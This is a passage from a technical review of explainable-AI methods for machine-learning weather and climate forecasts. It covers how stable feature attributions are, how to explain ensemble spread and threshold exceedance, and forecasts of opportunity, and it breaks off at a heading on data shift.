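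Suppose a user wants to know from such a method whether raising an input would raise the forecast. Consider two models that forecast temperature from the strength of the southerly wind alone, with the reference at 0 and today's value at 1. Model A's forecast rises by 2 °C per unit of wind. Model B's rises by 3 °C over the first half unit and then falls by 1 °C over the second, perhaps because stronger wind brings cloud. Both forecast 2 °C above the reference, so a complete method must give the wind, the only input, a share of +2 °C in both. Slightly more wind would raise A's forecast and lower B's, but the user could not tell from the attribution which model they had.

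The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. A user who sees only a complete and linear attribution, and must choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near today's input, can't be sure of doing better than guessing. In forecasting terms, the user's guaranteed hit rate never exceeds the worst false-alarm rate. The theorem requires that the reference lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about, and that the model could be any member of a rich family, such as ordinary neural networks. A zero share is no more reliable than a positive one. If model B fell all the way back to 0 °C, the wind would get no credit even though the forecast depended steeply on it.

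These are worst-case results, so real networks might behave better. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the explanations had predicted how the network responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient did much better on some small tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. None of the datasets concerned weather, although a grid of temperatures is more like an image than a small table.

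The theorem still allows several uses of attributions. If the model is linear, they do reveal its behaviour. The gradient correctly gives the effect of a small enough change. An attribution can also divide today's departure from normal among the inputs. The synthetic benchmarks tested this use, which is why Integrated Gradients could score 0.8 on them. The theorem rules out using the same map to predict what would happen if the weather were different.

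To find out whether changing an input would change the forecast, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model again. They calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%, assuming that the output never changes faster than the input. With ten inputs varying freely, a 90% chance of detection takes about 20,000 runs. With a single input, it takes five. Testing the London forecast with cooler French ground therefore takes only a few runs, provided that the forecaster also cools the air just above the ground and treats the whole change as one input.

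## How much an explanation varies when the model is uncertain

Training a network is partly random, so a weather service that trained its model twice on the same data would get two networks with about the same average error but possibly different explanations. For Wednesday's heat, one might highlight soil in France and the other the Bay of Biscay. A forecaster who sees only one explanation map can't tell that the other differs. If such disagreements occurred mainly on days when the forecast was uncertain, the ensemble spread would give some warning of them.

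### Why a map changes

An explanation map can change for reasons other than a second training run. Some explanation methods draw random samples, so they give a slightly different map each time. Input changes well within the error of the analysis can also move the highlighted areas. To separate these effects, researchers vary one thing and hold the others fixed.

| What the researcher varies | What stays fixed | What the difference measures |
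|---|---|---|
| Random samples inside the explanation method | Network and input | Noise that more computing would remove |
| The input, slightly | Network and samples | How abruptly the network's response changes around today's weather |
| The random start of training | Training data, input and samples | What the training data left undecided |

Sampling noise is the easiest to deal with. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) measures it by explaining the same input J times and taking the variance of each feature's scores. The gradient and LRP give the same map every time, so they have no sampling noise. Masking can be very noisy. In the GeoXplain tests, the correlation between repeated maps rose from 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. If independent noise is the only difference between two maps, using k times as many masks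 should raise a correlation of r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.06 and k = 1,024/32 = 32, this gives 0.67, almost exactly the 0.68 observed. So those maps differed because there were too few masks, and a correlation of 0.95 would take about 9,000.

A small change in the input can change an explanation, and rerunning the method on the same input doesn't reveal this. Hill and colleagues give the example of two patients who have similar cholesterol levels and sodium intake and receive the same diagnosis from a model. The boundary between the two possible diagnoses is very crooked near these patients, so the main factor according to the gradient is cholesterol for one and sodium for the other. A forecasting model that only predicts whether London will pass 40 °C could behave the same way on two nearly identical days.

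Their method fits a statistical surface through the explanations of many similar inputs and assigns more uncertainty where the model's decision boundary is more complicated. They tested it on tabular data and images. It has to sample points along the boundary, which would be much harder for a weather model with millions of inputs.

### From one map to a distribution of maps

To find out what the training data left undecided, researchers need many networks that fit the data about equally well. One way to get them is a Bayesian neural network. In an ordinary network, each weight (an adjustable parameter) is a single number. In a Bayesian network, the weights W have a probability distribution that depends on the training data D:

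p(W | D) ∝ p(D | W) × p(W)

Here p(W) is the distribution of the weights assumed before training, and p(D | W) measures how well a given set of weights accounts for the data. Where the data barely constrain a weight, its distribution stays wide. Researchers cannot compute the resulting distribution exactly for a large network, so they approximate it, often with a normal distribution for each weight.

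Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, use this distribution to produce many explanations instead of one. They draw a set of weights, which gives an ordinary network, explain its output with an existing method such as LRP, and then repeat with a new set. After 100 draws, each pixel has 100 relevance values.

Their approach also works for many networks not trained with Bayesian methods. Developers often train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Leaving dropout on after training gives a slightly different network on each run, without retraining. A set of separately trained networks serves the same purpose, but each one needs a full training run.

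The percentiles of these values show how far the networks agree. Suppose 100 networks explain a forecast of 39 °C for London, and their attributions for three areas come out as follows:

| Area | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground temperature, northern France | +0.6 °C | +1.9 °C | +3.1 °C |
| Sea temperature, Bay of Biscay | −0.7 °C | +0.3 °C | +1.2 °C |
| Cloud over Ireland | −1.4 °C | −0.8 °C | −0.2 °C |

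The 5th percentile for the French ground is positive, so the ground raises the forecast in about 95% of the networks. The Irish cloud lowers it in about 95%. The networks disagree about whether the sea raises or lowers the forecast, so a forecaster should ignore the sea's contribution, even though a map of the medians would colour the sea faintly red.

In one example from Bykov and colleagues, a network correctly recognised a castle in a photograph, and standard LRP highlighted both the castle and a nearby lamppost. In the 5th-percentile map, the castle stayed positive and the lamppost turned negative. The researchers also deleted pixels in order of relevance and measured how quickly the network lost confidence in the right answer. On both handwritten digits and photographs, the 5th-percentile map identified the most relevant pixels more accurately than standard LRP did. The median map looked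 almost the same as standard LRP, so an ordinary explanation is close to the middle of the distribution and does not show how wide the distribution is.

A percentile map has to be read one place at a time. Suppose one network attributes 4 °C of extra warmth as 3 °C to soil and 1 °C to pressure, and another does the reverse. The lower value for each is 1 °C, so a map of the lower values adds up to only 2 °C and matches neither network's explanation. If half the networks relied entirely on soil and the other half entirely on pressure, the 5th percentile would be zero for both, even though every network had a clear explanation.

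The spread also leaves out part of the predictive uncertainty. Networks drawn in this way differ only where the training data were too sparse to constrain them. A forecast can also be uncertain because the weather itself is unpredictable, as when a front may or may not reach London before the hot air does. The position of the front might then matter most in all 100 networks, and their explanations would be nearly identical even though the temperature was uncertain by 6 °C.

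### Two explanation methods for the same ocean

Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested whether explanations vary more where predictions are uncertain. Their Bayesian network sorted points of the ocean into six regimes, A to F, each with its own balance of forces. Its eight inputs included the depth and slopes of the sea floor, the height and slopes of the sea surface, and the twisting effect of the wind. The researchers trained it on all the oceans except the Atlantic, where it was then right 80% of the time, about as often as an ordinary network.

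They measured the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy:

H = − Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of regime j. Entropy is zero if the network gives one regime a probability of 100%, and highest if all six are equally likely. It tended to be higher where the network was wrong, so it was a useful guide to the predictions.

Clare and colleagues then drew ordinary networks from the Bayesian one and explained each with LRP and with SHAP. Eight inputs have only 256 subsets, so they could compute SHAP exactly. The LRP values varied much more from network to network. LRP depends on the weights, so it reflects any difference in how two networks work internally. SHAP uses only the outputs, so networks with the same outputs get the same SHAP values even if their weights differ.

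The spread in SHAP is more relevant to a forecaster than the spread in LRP, because differences inside the networks that don't change the forecast can't affect a warning. But networks that agree on familiar weather may disagree on unfamiliar weather, and LRP might give an earlier hint of that.

SHAP and LRP disagreed mostly where entropy was high. In regime A, where most of the errors occurred, the east–west slope of the sea surface strongly supported the prediction according to SHAP and strongly opposed it according to LRP. But the methods also disagreed in regime B, where the network was generally confident and accurate. There, the depth of the sea floor supported the prediction according to SHAP and opposed it according to LRP. In regime F, predictions had low entropy, yet the role LRP gave to the north–south slope of the sea surface ranged from negative to positive across networks. Explanations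 are therefore more likely to agree when predictions are confident, but they can still differ.

Clare and colleagues conclude that the two methods generally agree. Across 42 combinations of regime and input, counting the two slopes of the sea floor as one input, the methods gave the same assessment in 25 and opposite signs in six. One reversal in seven is a lot for anyone who has to act on a single map. The criterion for colouring a point on their maps is also fairly lenient. The sign only has to hold from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so up to a quarter of the networks could give a coloured point the opposite sign.

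### Drought forecasts in Bangladesh

In *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales*, Ahnaf and Sarkar (November 2026) used separately trained models to forecast a drought index for the eight divisions of Bangladesh, one to three months ahead. The index takes the rainfall over the past 3, 6 or 12 months, subtracts the water that the air could have evaporated in that time, and expresses the difference as a departure from normal for the time of year. A month with a value of −1 or lower counts as a drought month.

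They compared five models, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and four neural networks. The networks were a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network that reads the months forwards and backwards (Bi-LSTM), a hybrid of the two, and a recurrent network that first splits the index into slow and fast oscillations. They trained each configuration five times from different random seeds on data through 2018 and tested it on 2019 to 2024, which gave 576 pairs of forecast and outcome.

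The reference forecast was persistence. It is hard to beat with a long index, because the 12-month index for July shares eleven of its months with the one for June. One month ahead, persistence alone accounted for 85% of the variance of the 12-month index, against 32% for the 3-month index. Ahnaf and Sarkar scored each model by its skill over persistence:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of persistence)

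For each index they chose one network and explained its one-month forecasts with a gradient-based version of SHAP, separately for every seed.

| Index | Network | Skill one month ahead, with range over seeds | Most important inputs in the five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month | Hybrid | 0.41 (0.39 to 0.43) | Rainfall, past index and sunshine always in the top three; the first two swap places |
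| 6-month | Bi-LSTM | 0.35 (0.30 to 0.41) | The same three; rainfall always first, the other two swap places |
| 12-month | CNN | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.19) | Past index always first; rainfall second in four seeds; the rest change |

The explanations were most stable where the model clearly improved on persistence. For the 12-month index, the improvement was so small that the 95% interval for skill, which also accounts for the short test period, included zero. A Bi-LSTM trained on the same data scored between −0.01 and 0.27 depending on the seed. Three cases are weak evidence for a general pattern, but the El Niño explanations also became less stable at the lead times that were hardest to forecast.

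Some of this variation probably has a harmless cause. Rainfall and cloud cover correlate at 0.85 in these data, so explanations of networks that forecast equally well can divide importance between the two differently. A forecaster can rely only on what those explanations have in common.

How stable an explanation looks also depends on how stability is measured. Ahnaf and Sarkar checked whether each input, averaged over the test period, pushed the forecast in the same direction in all five seeds. Six of the eight inputs passed for the 12-month index and three for each of the shorter indices, so by this measure the least skilful model had the most consistent explanation. An input with no real effect would pass by luck one time in 16, too rarely to explain six passes. The researchers attribute the consistent push from the past index to the test years, when more than a third of the months were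 in drought and the networks kept correcting the forecast upwards, towards normal.

The networks forecast the change since the last observed value, so the SHAP values explain only that change. Dry past conditions push the forecast change up because droughts tend to fade. A reader who expected the SHAP values to explain the drought index itself could easily conclude that the networks had learned the relationship backwards.

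#### High skill, no droughts detected

Ahnaf and Sarkar also found that, one month ahead, the hybrid network for the 3-month index caught 42 of 119 drought months on average. Persistence caught 66, but with more than twice as many false alarms. So a network with clear skill and a steady ranking of inputs still missed nearly two-thirds of the drought months. Three months ahead it caught almost none, although its skill had fallen only from 0.41 to 0.36.

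XGBoost's skill on the 3-month index three months ahead was 0.439, the highest in the study, but it missed all 119 drought months in every seed. Four of the five seeds never forecast a drought, and the fifth did so once, incorrectly.

The score is high because the reference forecast, persistence, was poor. At that lead time, the mean squared error of persistence was 1.989 times the variance of the index. XGBoost's error was 1.115 times the variance, which gives a skill of 1 − 1.115/1.989 = 0.439. A constant forecast equal to the test-period average has an error of exactly one variance, so its skill is higher, at 1 − 1/1.989 = 0.497, although nobody could have known that average in advance.

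Today's rainfall correlates at 0.54 with the 3-month index two months later, but at only 0.06 three months later, when none of the index's months overlap with the data. With so little information, a model trained to reduce squared error predicts values close to the average and seldom reaches the drought threshold. Ahnaf and Sarkar didn't explain XGBoost's forecasts, though SHAP could easily have ranked its inputs. Even a perfectly faithful ranking could have been useless to a warning service, because it would have explained small changes in a forecast that practically never signals a drought.

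Only forecasts of the 6-month index remained useful two and three months ahead. At three months, the Bi-LSTM detected 56 of 156 drought months with 24 false alarms, while persistence detected 70 with 101 false alarms. Ahnaf and Sarkar advise services to adopt a model only if it beats persistence both in squared error and at detecting droughts. Their best model doesn't quite meet that standard, because its small lead over persistence is within the uncertainty when hits, misses and false alarms are counted together. A service that especially wants to avoid false alarms might still prefer it.

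### Averaging maps of things that move

To reduce variation between explanation maps, the widely used SmoothGrad method adds random noise to the input several times, computes the gradient each time and averages the maps point by point. This works if the noise makes each point slightly too bright or too dark, but in a weather model noise also moves the pattern. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* measures how far the pattern moves.

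In one study, researchers used a Météo-France network that forecasts one hour at a time on a 2.5 km grid over France. They explained its rainfall forecasts for the Paris area in terms of the west–east wind about 10 km up. When they added moderate noise to the wind, the forecast error rose by less than 1%, but the centre of the explanation map shifted by 10 to 15 km on average. For a forecast five hours ahead, the shift reached about 115 km.

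Explanations vary partly because of how such networks compress a map. Max pooling, a common operation, keeps only the largest value in each small window, and the backward pass returns the gradient only to that value's location. If noise makes a neighbouring point the largest, the gradient moves there. Attention layers, which select the parts of the map to combine, can also switch from one area to another after a small change.

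Averaging displaced maps gives a blur, as averaging storm tracks does. The remedy is to average the positions. The researchers take the absolute values of each map and rescale them to add up to 1, so that the map is like a pile of sand spread over France. The distance between two maps is then the cost of moving the sand from one arrangement to the other, where each grain costs the square of the distance it travels. WassersteinGrad looks for the map μ* that is closest to all the maps μ₁ … μ_N in this sense:

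μ* = the map μ that minimises Σᵢ W₂²(μ, μᵢ)

Suppose one map has all its sand at 0 km and another has all of it at 30 km. The ordinary average puts half the sand at each place. Turning that average into either original map means moving half the sand 30 km. Weighting the squared distance by the fraction of sand moved gives 0.5 × 30² = 450 for each map, or 900 in total. A single pile at 15 km gives 15² = 225 for each map, or 450 in total. WassersteinGrad minimizes this total, so it produces one sharp feature halfway between the two.

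The computation takes about twice as long as SmoothGrad. Taking absolute values loses the sign, so the map can't show whether the wind raised or lowered the rainfall. A second version recovers the sign by multiplying the result by the original gradient.

In tests on 100 heavy-rain events, the method was far more robust than SmoothGrad. For one-hour forecasts, one measure of how much the pattern changes under noise was about 21 times lower. Faithfulness improved only slightly, with a score of 0.762 at five hours compared with 0.757 for SmoothGrad, each with a standard error of about 0.017. These results are good evidence that the map is steadier, but very little evidence that it describes the network better.

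The tests cover one network, one region and one pair of variables. The noise is unrealistic because it is independent at every grid point, whereas errors in an analysis vary smoothly from place to place. The researchers propose testing physically realistic perturbations next. WassersteinGrad could also mislead if the maps differ in substance. If half of them highlighted the Bay of Biscay and half the Alps, the method would highlight central France, which none of them did. A forecaster should look at a few of the individual maps before averaging them by any method.

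### Stability by construction

WassersteinGrad is one of several methods that make explanations steadier by design. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, adjust Integrated Gradients, which can give very different maps for two pictures that look identical and that the network classifies in the same way. Their method follows the same line from the reference state to the input. At each step it takes the change in the output, df, and divides it among the inputs in shares that add up to 1:

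share of input i = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for input i, and τ is a setting the user chooses. Inputs with steeper gradients get larger shares, and a larger τ makes the shares more even.

Myana and colleagues split the effect of a small input change into two parts. The first is the change in the network's response, which a faithful explanation ought to show. The second comes from the shares shifting as the gradients fluctuate, and their upper limit on this part is proportional to 1/τ. On image classifiers, the method's maps were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. It also led by an average of 0.44% on tests of whether it ranks the important pixels correctly.

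The formula shows why a large gain in stability can bring little gain in accuracy. As τ grows very large, every input gets the same share, so the map is blank for every picture and hardly reacts to noise. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that too large a τ removes the distinction between inputs, and they chose its value by experiment. Another drawback for weather forecasts is that the shares are never negative. At a step where the forecast temperature rises, every input gets some credit for the rise, including any cloud that was limiting it.

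### When all the maps agree

It is tempting to treat a narrow spread as a sign that the explanation is right. Suppose the correct share for some input is a, and network i gives it

aᵢ = a + b + dᵢ

where b is an error common to all the networks and dᵢ is network i's own deviation. The spread depends only on the dᵢ. Averaging more networks brings the result closer to a + b, and the agreement looks just as good if b is large.

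Networks trained on the same data can share an error. Ahnaf and Sarkar calculated the drought index from weather-station rainfall as well as from ERA5, with the same estimate of evaporation. For the 3-month index, ERA5 showed a drought in 65% of the months in which the stations did, and for the 12-month index, in 52%. All their models learned from ERA5, so networks trained from five different seeds can agree perfectly on why a drought is coming when the stations show none. When they scored the 6-month forecasts for 2019 to 2022 against the station index, skill over persistence fell from 0.37 to 0.12, a drop that could not be seen in the variation between seeds.

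The explanation method can also introduce an error that is shared across networks. In regime C of the ocean study, LRP gave sea surface height no relevance, while SHAP gave it strong positive relevance. Both results varied little between networks, and the network's predictions were confident. Clare and colleagues suggest that the wind has such large weights in this regime that all other inputs look negligible in LRP, although the output still responds to sea surface height. Each method may be right about what it measures, but a researcher who had used only LRP would have seen consistent maps and dismissed an input that changes the prediction.

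Agreement between methods doesn't show that an explanation is physically right either. Both methods gave the slope of the sea floor little relevance in every regime, except in a few key areas, and this hardly varied between networks. Yet the equations that define the regimes make the slope important for some of them, above all A and B. The explanation may still be faithful to the network, which predicts regime B well and may have found another way to recognise it. In that case the maps describe the network correctly but not the ocean, and a narrow spread between networks doesn't rule this out.

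Researchers can expose a shared error only by varying what the networks have in common. For example, they could train some networks on ERA5 and others on ECMWF's operational analysis, which would show whether the explanations depend on the dataset. They could also vary the network design and the explanation method.

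## Which inputs make a forecast uncertain

An explanation map usually describes the central forecast, such as the ensemble mean. A heat warning depends on the chance of passing a threshold, which is affected by the spread as well as the mean. Suppose the mean forecast for London is 37 °C, with normally distributed errors. The chance of passing 40 °C is 0.1% if the standard deviation is 1 °C and 16% if it is 3 °C. Both forecasts could have the same explanation map, and it would not show which inputs account for the wider spread.

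### Explaining a predicted spread

Some networks forecast a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Each is a single number, so the usual explanation methods work on either. Brettin, Zanna and Barnes (2025), in *Uncertainty-permitting machine learning reveals sources of dynamic sea level predictability*, built such forecasts of sea level up to 180 days ahead. One network learned the mean. Another received the same inputs (the winds and the temperature and height of the sea surface) and learned how large the errors of that mean tend to be, by minimizing the average of

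log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²

where y is the true value. If the squared errors in similar conditions average 4, this is lowest at σ² = 4.

If a forecast is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of exceeding a threshold T is 1 − Φ(z), where z = (T − μ)/σ. A small change in the inputs alters this chance in proportion to δμ + z δσ, so the standard deviation matters more the further the threshold lies above the mean. With a mean of 37 °C, a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and a threshold of 40 °C, the chance is 2.3%. An input that raises the mean by 0.5 °C increases the chance to 4.8%, while one that raises the standard deviation by the same amount increases it to 6.7%. Brettin and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients only to the network that predicts the mean, so their maps show which inputs favour a high sea level but not which make the forecast confident.

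### Splitting the variance of an ensemble

In an ensemble, the spread comes from the members' disagreement. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain each member separately and then measure how the explanations vary. If aᵢ is the share of input i in a member's forecast, the variance of the ensemble is

s² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)

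with the covariance taken across the members. The terms with i = j belong to single inputs and the others to pairs.

Suppose three ensemble members forecast how far Wednesday's temperature will be above normal from two inputs, the strength of the high pressure and the dryness of the soil. Today's inputs are (2, 1). The members' weights are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and each member multiplies the inputs by its own weights and adds the two products.

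| Member's weights | Forecast | Share of high pressure | Share of dry soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 °C | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 °C | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 4 °C | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 3 °C | 2 | 1 |
| Variance | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

High pressure accounts for two thirds of the mean forecast, but it contributes the same amount in every ensemble member. All of the variance comes from the soil, because the members differ in how strongly dry soil heats the air.

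The soil analysis is more worth checking than the pressure analysis, because an error in the pressure would shift all three members equally. A forecaster who saw only the explanation of the mean would check the pressure first. If recent rain had returned the soil to normal, its input would be 0 and all three members would forecast 2 °C. If the soil were twice as dry as the analysis indicated, they would forecast 2, 4 and 6 °C. A better observation of the soil could therefore shrink the spread or widen it. If the reading of 1 is right, though, no measurement of today's soil would show which member is correct. To find that out, the forecaster would have to compare the members on past dry spells.

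The pair terms matter when the members' disagreements about individual inputs offset each other. In the earlier example, two networks both forecast 4 °C of extra warmth, but one attributes 3 °C to soil and 1 °C to pressure, and the other does the reverse. Each input's share has a variance of 1. The covariance between the shares is −1 and counts twice, so the total variance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A map of the single-input terms alone would therefore show uncertainty even though the forecasts are identical.

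Even so, Bley and colleagues got better results without the pair terms. They trained ensembles of ten networks on seven tabular datasets, removed inputs in the order each explanation ranked them as sources of uncertainty, and measured how quickly the variance fell. Lower scores are better. Their LRP-based method scored 0.269 on average with only the single-input terms and 0.284 with the pair terms included. They suspect the pair terms lowered performance because they hold only close to the input being explained, and each removal moves the test further from it. LRP applied directly to the variance scored 0.288, only modestly worse than their best result, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.333 and the gradient 0.482.

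Pairs of inputs were more useful in a forecast of German electricity prices during Storm Sabine in February 2020. The ensemble's variance came partly from high renewable production coinciding with low demand around midnight. Bley and colleagues therefore looked at the difference between demand and renewable production. Over the whole month, the variance tended to be higher when that difference was small.

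The formula accounts for the whole variance only if each member's shares add up to its forecast. Shares measured against a reference state add up to the difference between the member's forecast and its output for that state, so the explanation leaves out any disagreement among members about the reference output.

### Explaining the members that pass the threshold

Variance includes spread both above and below the ensemble mean. If thunderstorms might hold Wednesday's temperature down, that possibility widens the ensemble on the cool side. Thunderstorms could therefore rank high among the sources of variance without raising the chance of 40 °C.

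Kanazawa and Gupta (2022), in *Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification with a Single Deterministic Neural Network*, explain only the part of the forecast distribution that the user chooses. Their network receives a random number along with the input, much as AIFS-SUBS does, and each random number produces one ensemble member. They keep the random numbers whose forecasts fall in the chosen range, compute SHAP values with each number held fixed, and average the SHAP values.

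In the soil example, if a warning requires 3.5 °C above normal, only the member with weights (1, 2) reaches the threshold. High pressure and dry soil each contribute 2 °C to its forecast, so dry soil supplies half of the tail forecast but only a third of the mean forecast. The tail forecast is 1 °C higher than the mean, and the soil accounts for all of that difference. The comparison with the mean is needed because, in the tail explanation alone, high pressure still accounts for half of the forecast, even though it doesn't distinguish this member from the others.

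Kanazawa and Gupta demonstrated the method as a proof of concept on one case from a dataset about sulfur gases with five inputs, where the important inputs differed between high and low concentrations. A weather ensemble would have too few members in the tail. For example, an event with a 2% chance would appear in only one of 51 members, and the explanation for that member may be peculiar to it. Averaging explanations across members can also blend different causes of the same heat, such as hot air from Spain in some members and dry local soil in others.

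### Better observations or more training data

In the soil example, the members had different weights. A single network with weights (1, 1) gives the same forecasts of 2, 3 and 4 °C when it starts from three analyses that put the soil's dryness at 0, 1 and 2. The shares are also the same, with the soil accounting for all the variance, but this time an accurate soil measurement would remove the spread. Because the attribution is the same in both cases, a forecaster has to know how the ensemble gets its spread to tell them apart.

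Materia, Palma García and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction of Climate Extremes*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the chaotic climate system, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the data and the machine-learning method. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) computes how strongly each input affects each kind of uncertainty. If an input strongly affects the aleatoric part, the paper suggests measuring related variables that the model lacks. If it strongly affects the epistemic part, the paper recommends monitoring the input closely to keep it within the range where the model is confident.

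Weather researchers have begun to use ensembles to separate uncertainty that comes from the observations from uncertainty that comes from the model. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) used Aardvark Weather, a model that forecasts directly from observations. They added random noise where the model turns observations into a starting state, drew seven such states, and ran seven forecasts from each with dropout switched on. The variance between the seven groups' averages estimates the observations' contribution to the uncertainty, and the variance within the groups estimates the model's.

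Observations accounted for only 13% of the variance one day ahead and 4% ten days ahead. To check the split, the researchers withheld data from IASI, a satellite instrument that was the model's most influential source. Over the first four days, the variance attributed to observations rose by 66 to 84%, while the variance attributed to the model changed by at most about 10%. This is good evidence that the variance attributed to observations does respond to them. But the total variance changed by only −3 to +4%, so a forecaster watching the overall spread would hardly have noticed that the data were missing.

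The 13% is a lower bound. At the start of the forecast, the spread was only 60% of what it should have been given the errors, and the dropout appears to have supplied some of the missing spread. When the researchers trained a version of the forecast step on noise-free starting states, the observations' share on day one rose from 14% to 25%. The system also has much larger errors than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (its CRPS is 71% worse one day ahead), so these proportions may not apply to a better model.

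*Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) combined eight sampled versions of a network with six perturbations of the atmospheric state. It grouped the members by network rather than by state, a choice that can change how much variance is attributed to each source. Suppose a state perturbation and a model perturbation can each be positive or negative, with all four combinations equally likely, and the forecast is 1 °C above average when their signs match and 1 °C below when they differ. The variance is 1. Grouping by state gives two groups with the same average, so all the variance is assigned to the model, while grouping by network assigns it all to the state. Real ensembles will rarely be this extreme, but this kind of split always assigns the joint effect of state and model to one of the two by convention.

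Hu and colleagues also compared forecasts of 88 tropical cyclones from 2023 made with the state perturbations alone and with the network samples alone. For 69 storms, at least one forecast had a smaller track error with the state perturbations. For 58, at least one had a smaller intensity error with the network samples. Chance alone could often produce one such forecast per storm. Among the forecasts that showed both patterns, the state perturbations cut the track error by 29%, while the network samples cut the pressure error by 3% and increased the wind error by 3%. These figures overstate the typical benefit because the researchers selected the forecasts for showing the patterns. The network samples usually spread the tracks more widely but predicted them less well, so the larger source of variance isn't necessarily the more informative one.

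Limited training data can also make an ensemble too narrow, leaving little variance to attribute to the inputs. Kanazawa and Gupta trained four versions of their network that differed only in the function applied inside each neuron. All four forecast accurately within the range of the training data, but outside it they behaved very differently, and only one widened its forecast distribution. On a day with unprecedented soil dryness, an explanation of the spread could omit the soil if every member extrapolated the same way.

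### Forecasts of opportunity

At long lead times, most forecasts are barely better than the long-run average, so it is often more useful to ask which inputs make a forecast unusually certain. Researchers call these more certain forecasts "forecasts of opportunity". Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks*, trained a small network on monthly maps of sea-surface temperature from 1950 to 2005. The network forecast whether the Seattle area would be warmer or colder than normal three months later.

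The network was right in 62% of 168 cases from 2006 to 2019. The most confident half of its forecasts were right 63% of the time, and the most confident tenth 82% of the time (14 of about 17). If confidence were unrelated to accuracy and every forecast had a 62% chance of being right, at least 14 of 17 would be right about 6% of the time, and more often if forecasts for neighbouring months tend to be right or wrong together.

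The researchers then used LRP to explain 63 forecasts that were both confident and correct, some of them from the training data. On average, the maps highlighted the El Niño region of the tropical Pacific, which is physically sensible. But the researchers did not average the maps for confident forecasts that were wrong. If those maps also highlighted El Niño, they would not help a forecaster decide when to trust the network.

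*Subseasonal Forecasts of Opportunity Identified by an Explainable Neural Network* (Mayer and Barnes, 2021) applies the same approach to forecasts for the North Atlantic some weeks ahead. LRP highlighted tropical regions that meteorologists already knew to influence weather further north, and a pattern that may be new.

Brettin and colleagues had far more data because they used climate-model simulations, with seven 250-year runs for training and one for testing. They trained networks for 6,590 places in the ocean. The 20% of forecasts with the smallest predicted σ had smaller errors than the average forecast at 99.4% of places 20 days ahead and at 98.2% 120 days ahead. In the case they examined, near Guam, the predicted spread was slightly too narrow, since 90.8% of the true values fell within two standard deviations, compared with 95.4% for a perfectly calibrated normal forecast. In the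 western Indian Ocean, predictability came from a local temperature pattern some weeks ahead and from El Niño at seasonal range.

This is much stronger evidence than the Seattle test that a network can identify its own better forecasts, but it applies only to one simulated climate. In simulations from the same climate model, *Assessing decadal variability of subseasonal forecasts of opportunity using explainable AI* found that the predictability of such forecasts varied from decade to decade. A forecasting service would have to keep checking whether its confident forecasts were still the more accurate ones.

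### Tests on operational ensembles

None of these studies applied variance or tail attribution to an ensemble that a weather service runs. The closest is *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022), which used Shapley values to identify the climate conditions in which a machine-learning correction was likely to improve ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for weeks three and four. A forecaster could use this to decide when to apply the correction, but it explains a difference in skill, not the spread of the ensemble.

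*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) analyses the spread that dropout creates in a research ensemble, which scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most measures in 2022. Cheon used a second network to break the model's internal activity into 2,048 simpler features. Dropout created variation mainly in the tropics, but the spread grew fastest in the storm tracks. Over three days, the spread of the pressure pattern about 5 km up grew by a factor of 4.2 near 50°N and 1.5 at the equator. The map of growth had a correlation of 0.91 with where, in theory, small disturbances should develop into storms.

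That match is reassuring about the model's physics, but a forecaster needs to know why today's forecast is more uncertain than usual. Even combined with the initial spread and the theoretical growth rate, 100 of the features explained only 5% of the departures from the usual three-day spread for the pressure pattern and 15% for surface temperature.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. Explaining all 51 members of a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps, using Integrated Gradients with eight points, would take 51 × 8 × 40 = 16,320 forward and backward passes. Testing pairs of inputs adds a statistical problem, because a model with 166 input fields has 13,695 pairs. If each pair were tested across the 51 members at the standard 5% significance level, nearly 700 would pass by chance, even if no two inputs' shares were related. Grouping the fields into a few physical features, the usual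 remedy for inputs that vary together, would help here too.

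## Whether explanations stay stable when the data shift

A weather model in service makes forecasts from data collected after its training data end. The new data always differ somewhat from the training data, which researchers call data shift. This shift can make an explanation wrong, or change it while leaving it correct. A forecaster comparing this summer's explanation maps with last summer's needs to know which has happened.

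### How the data change

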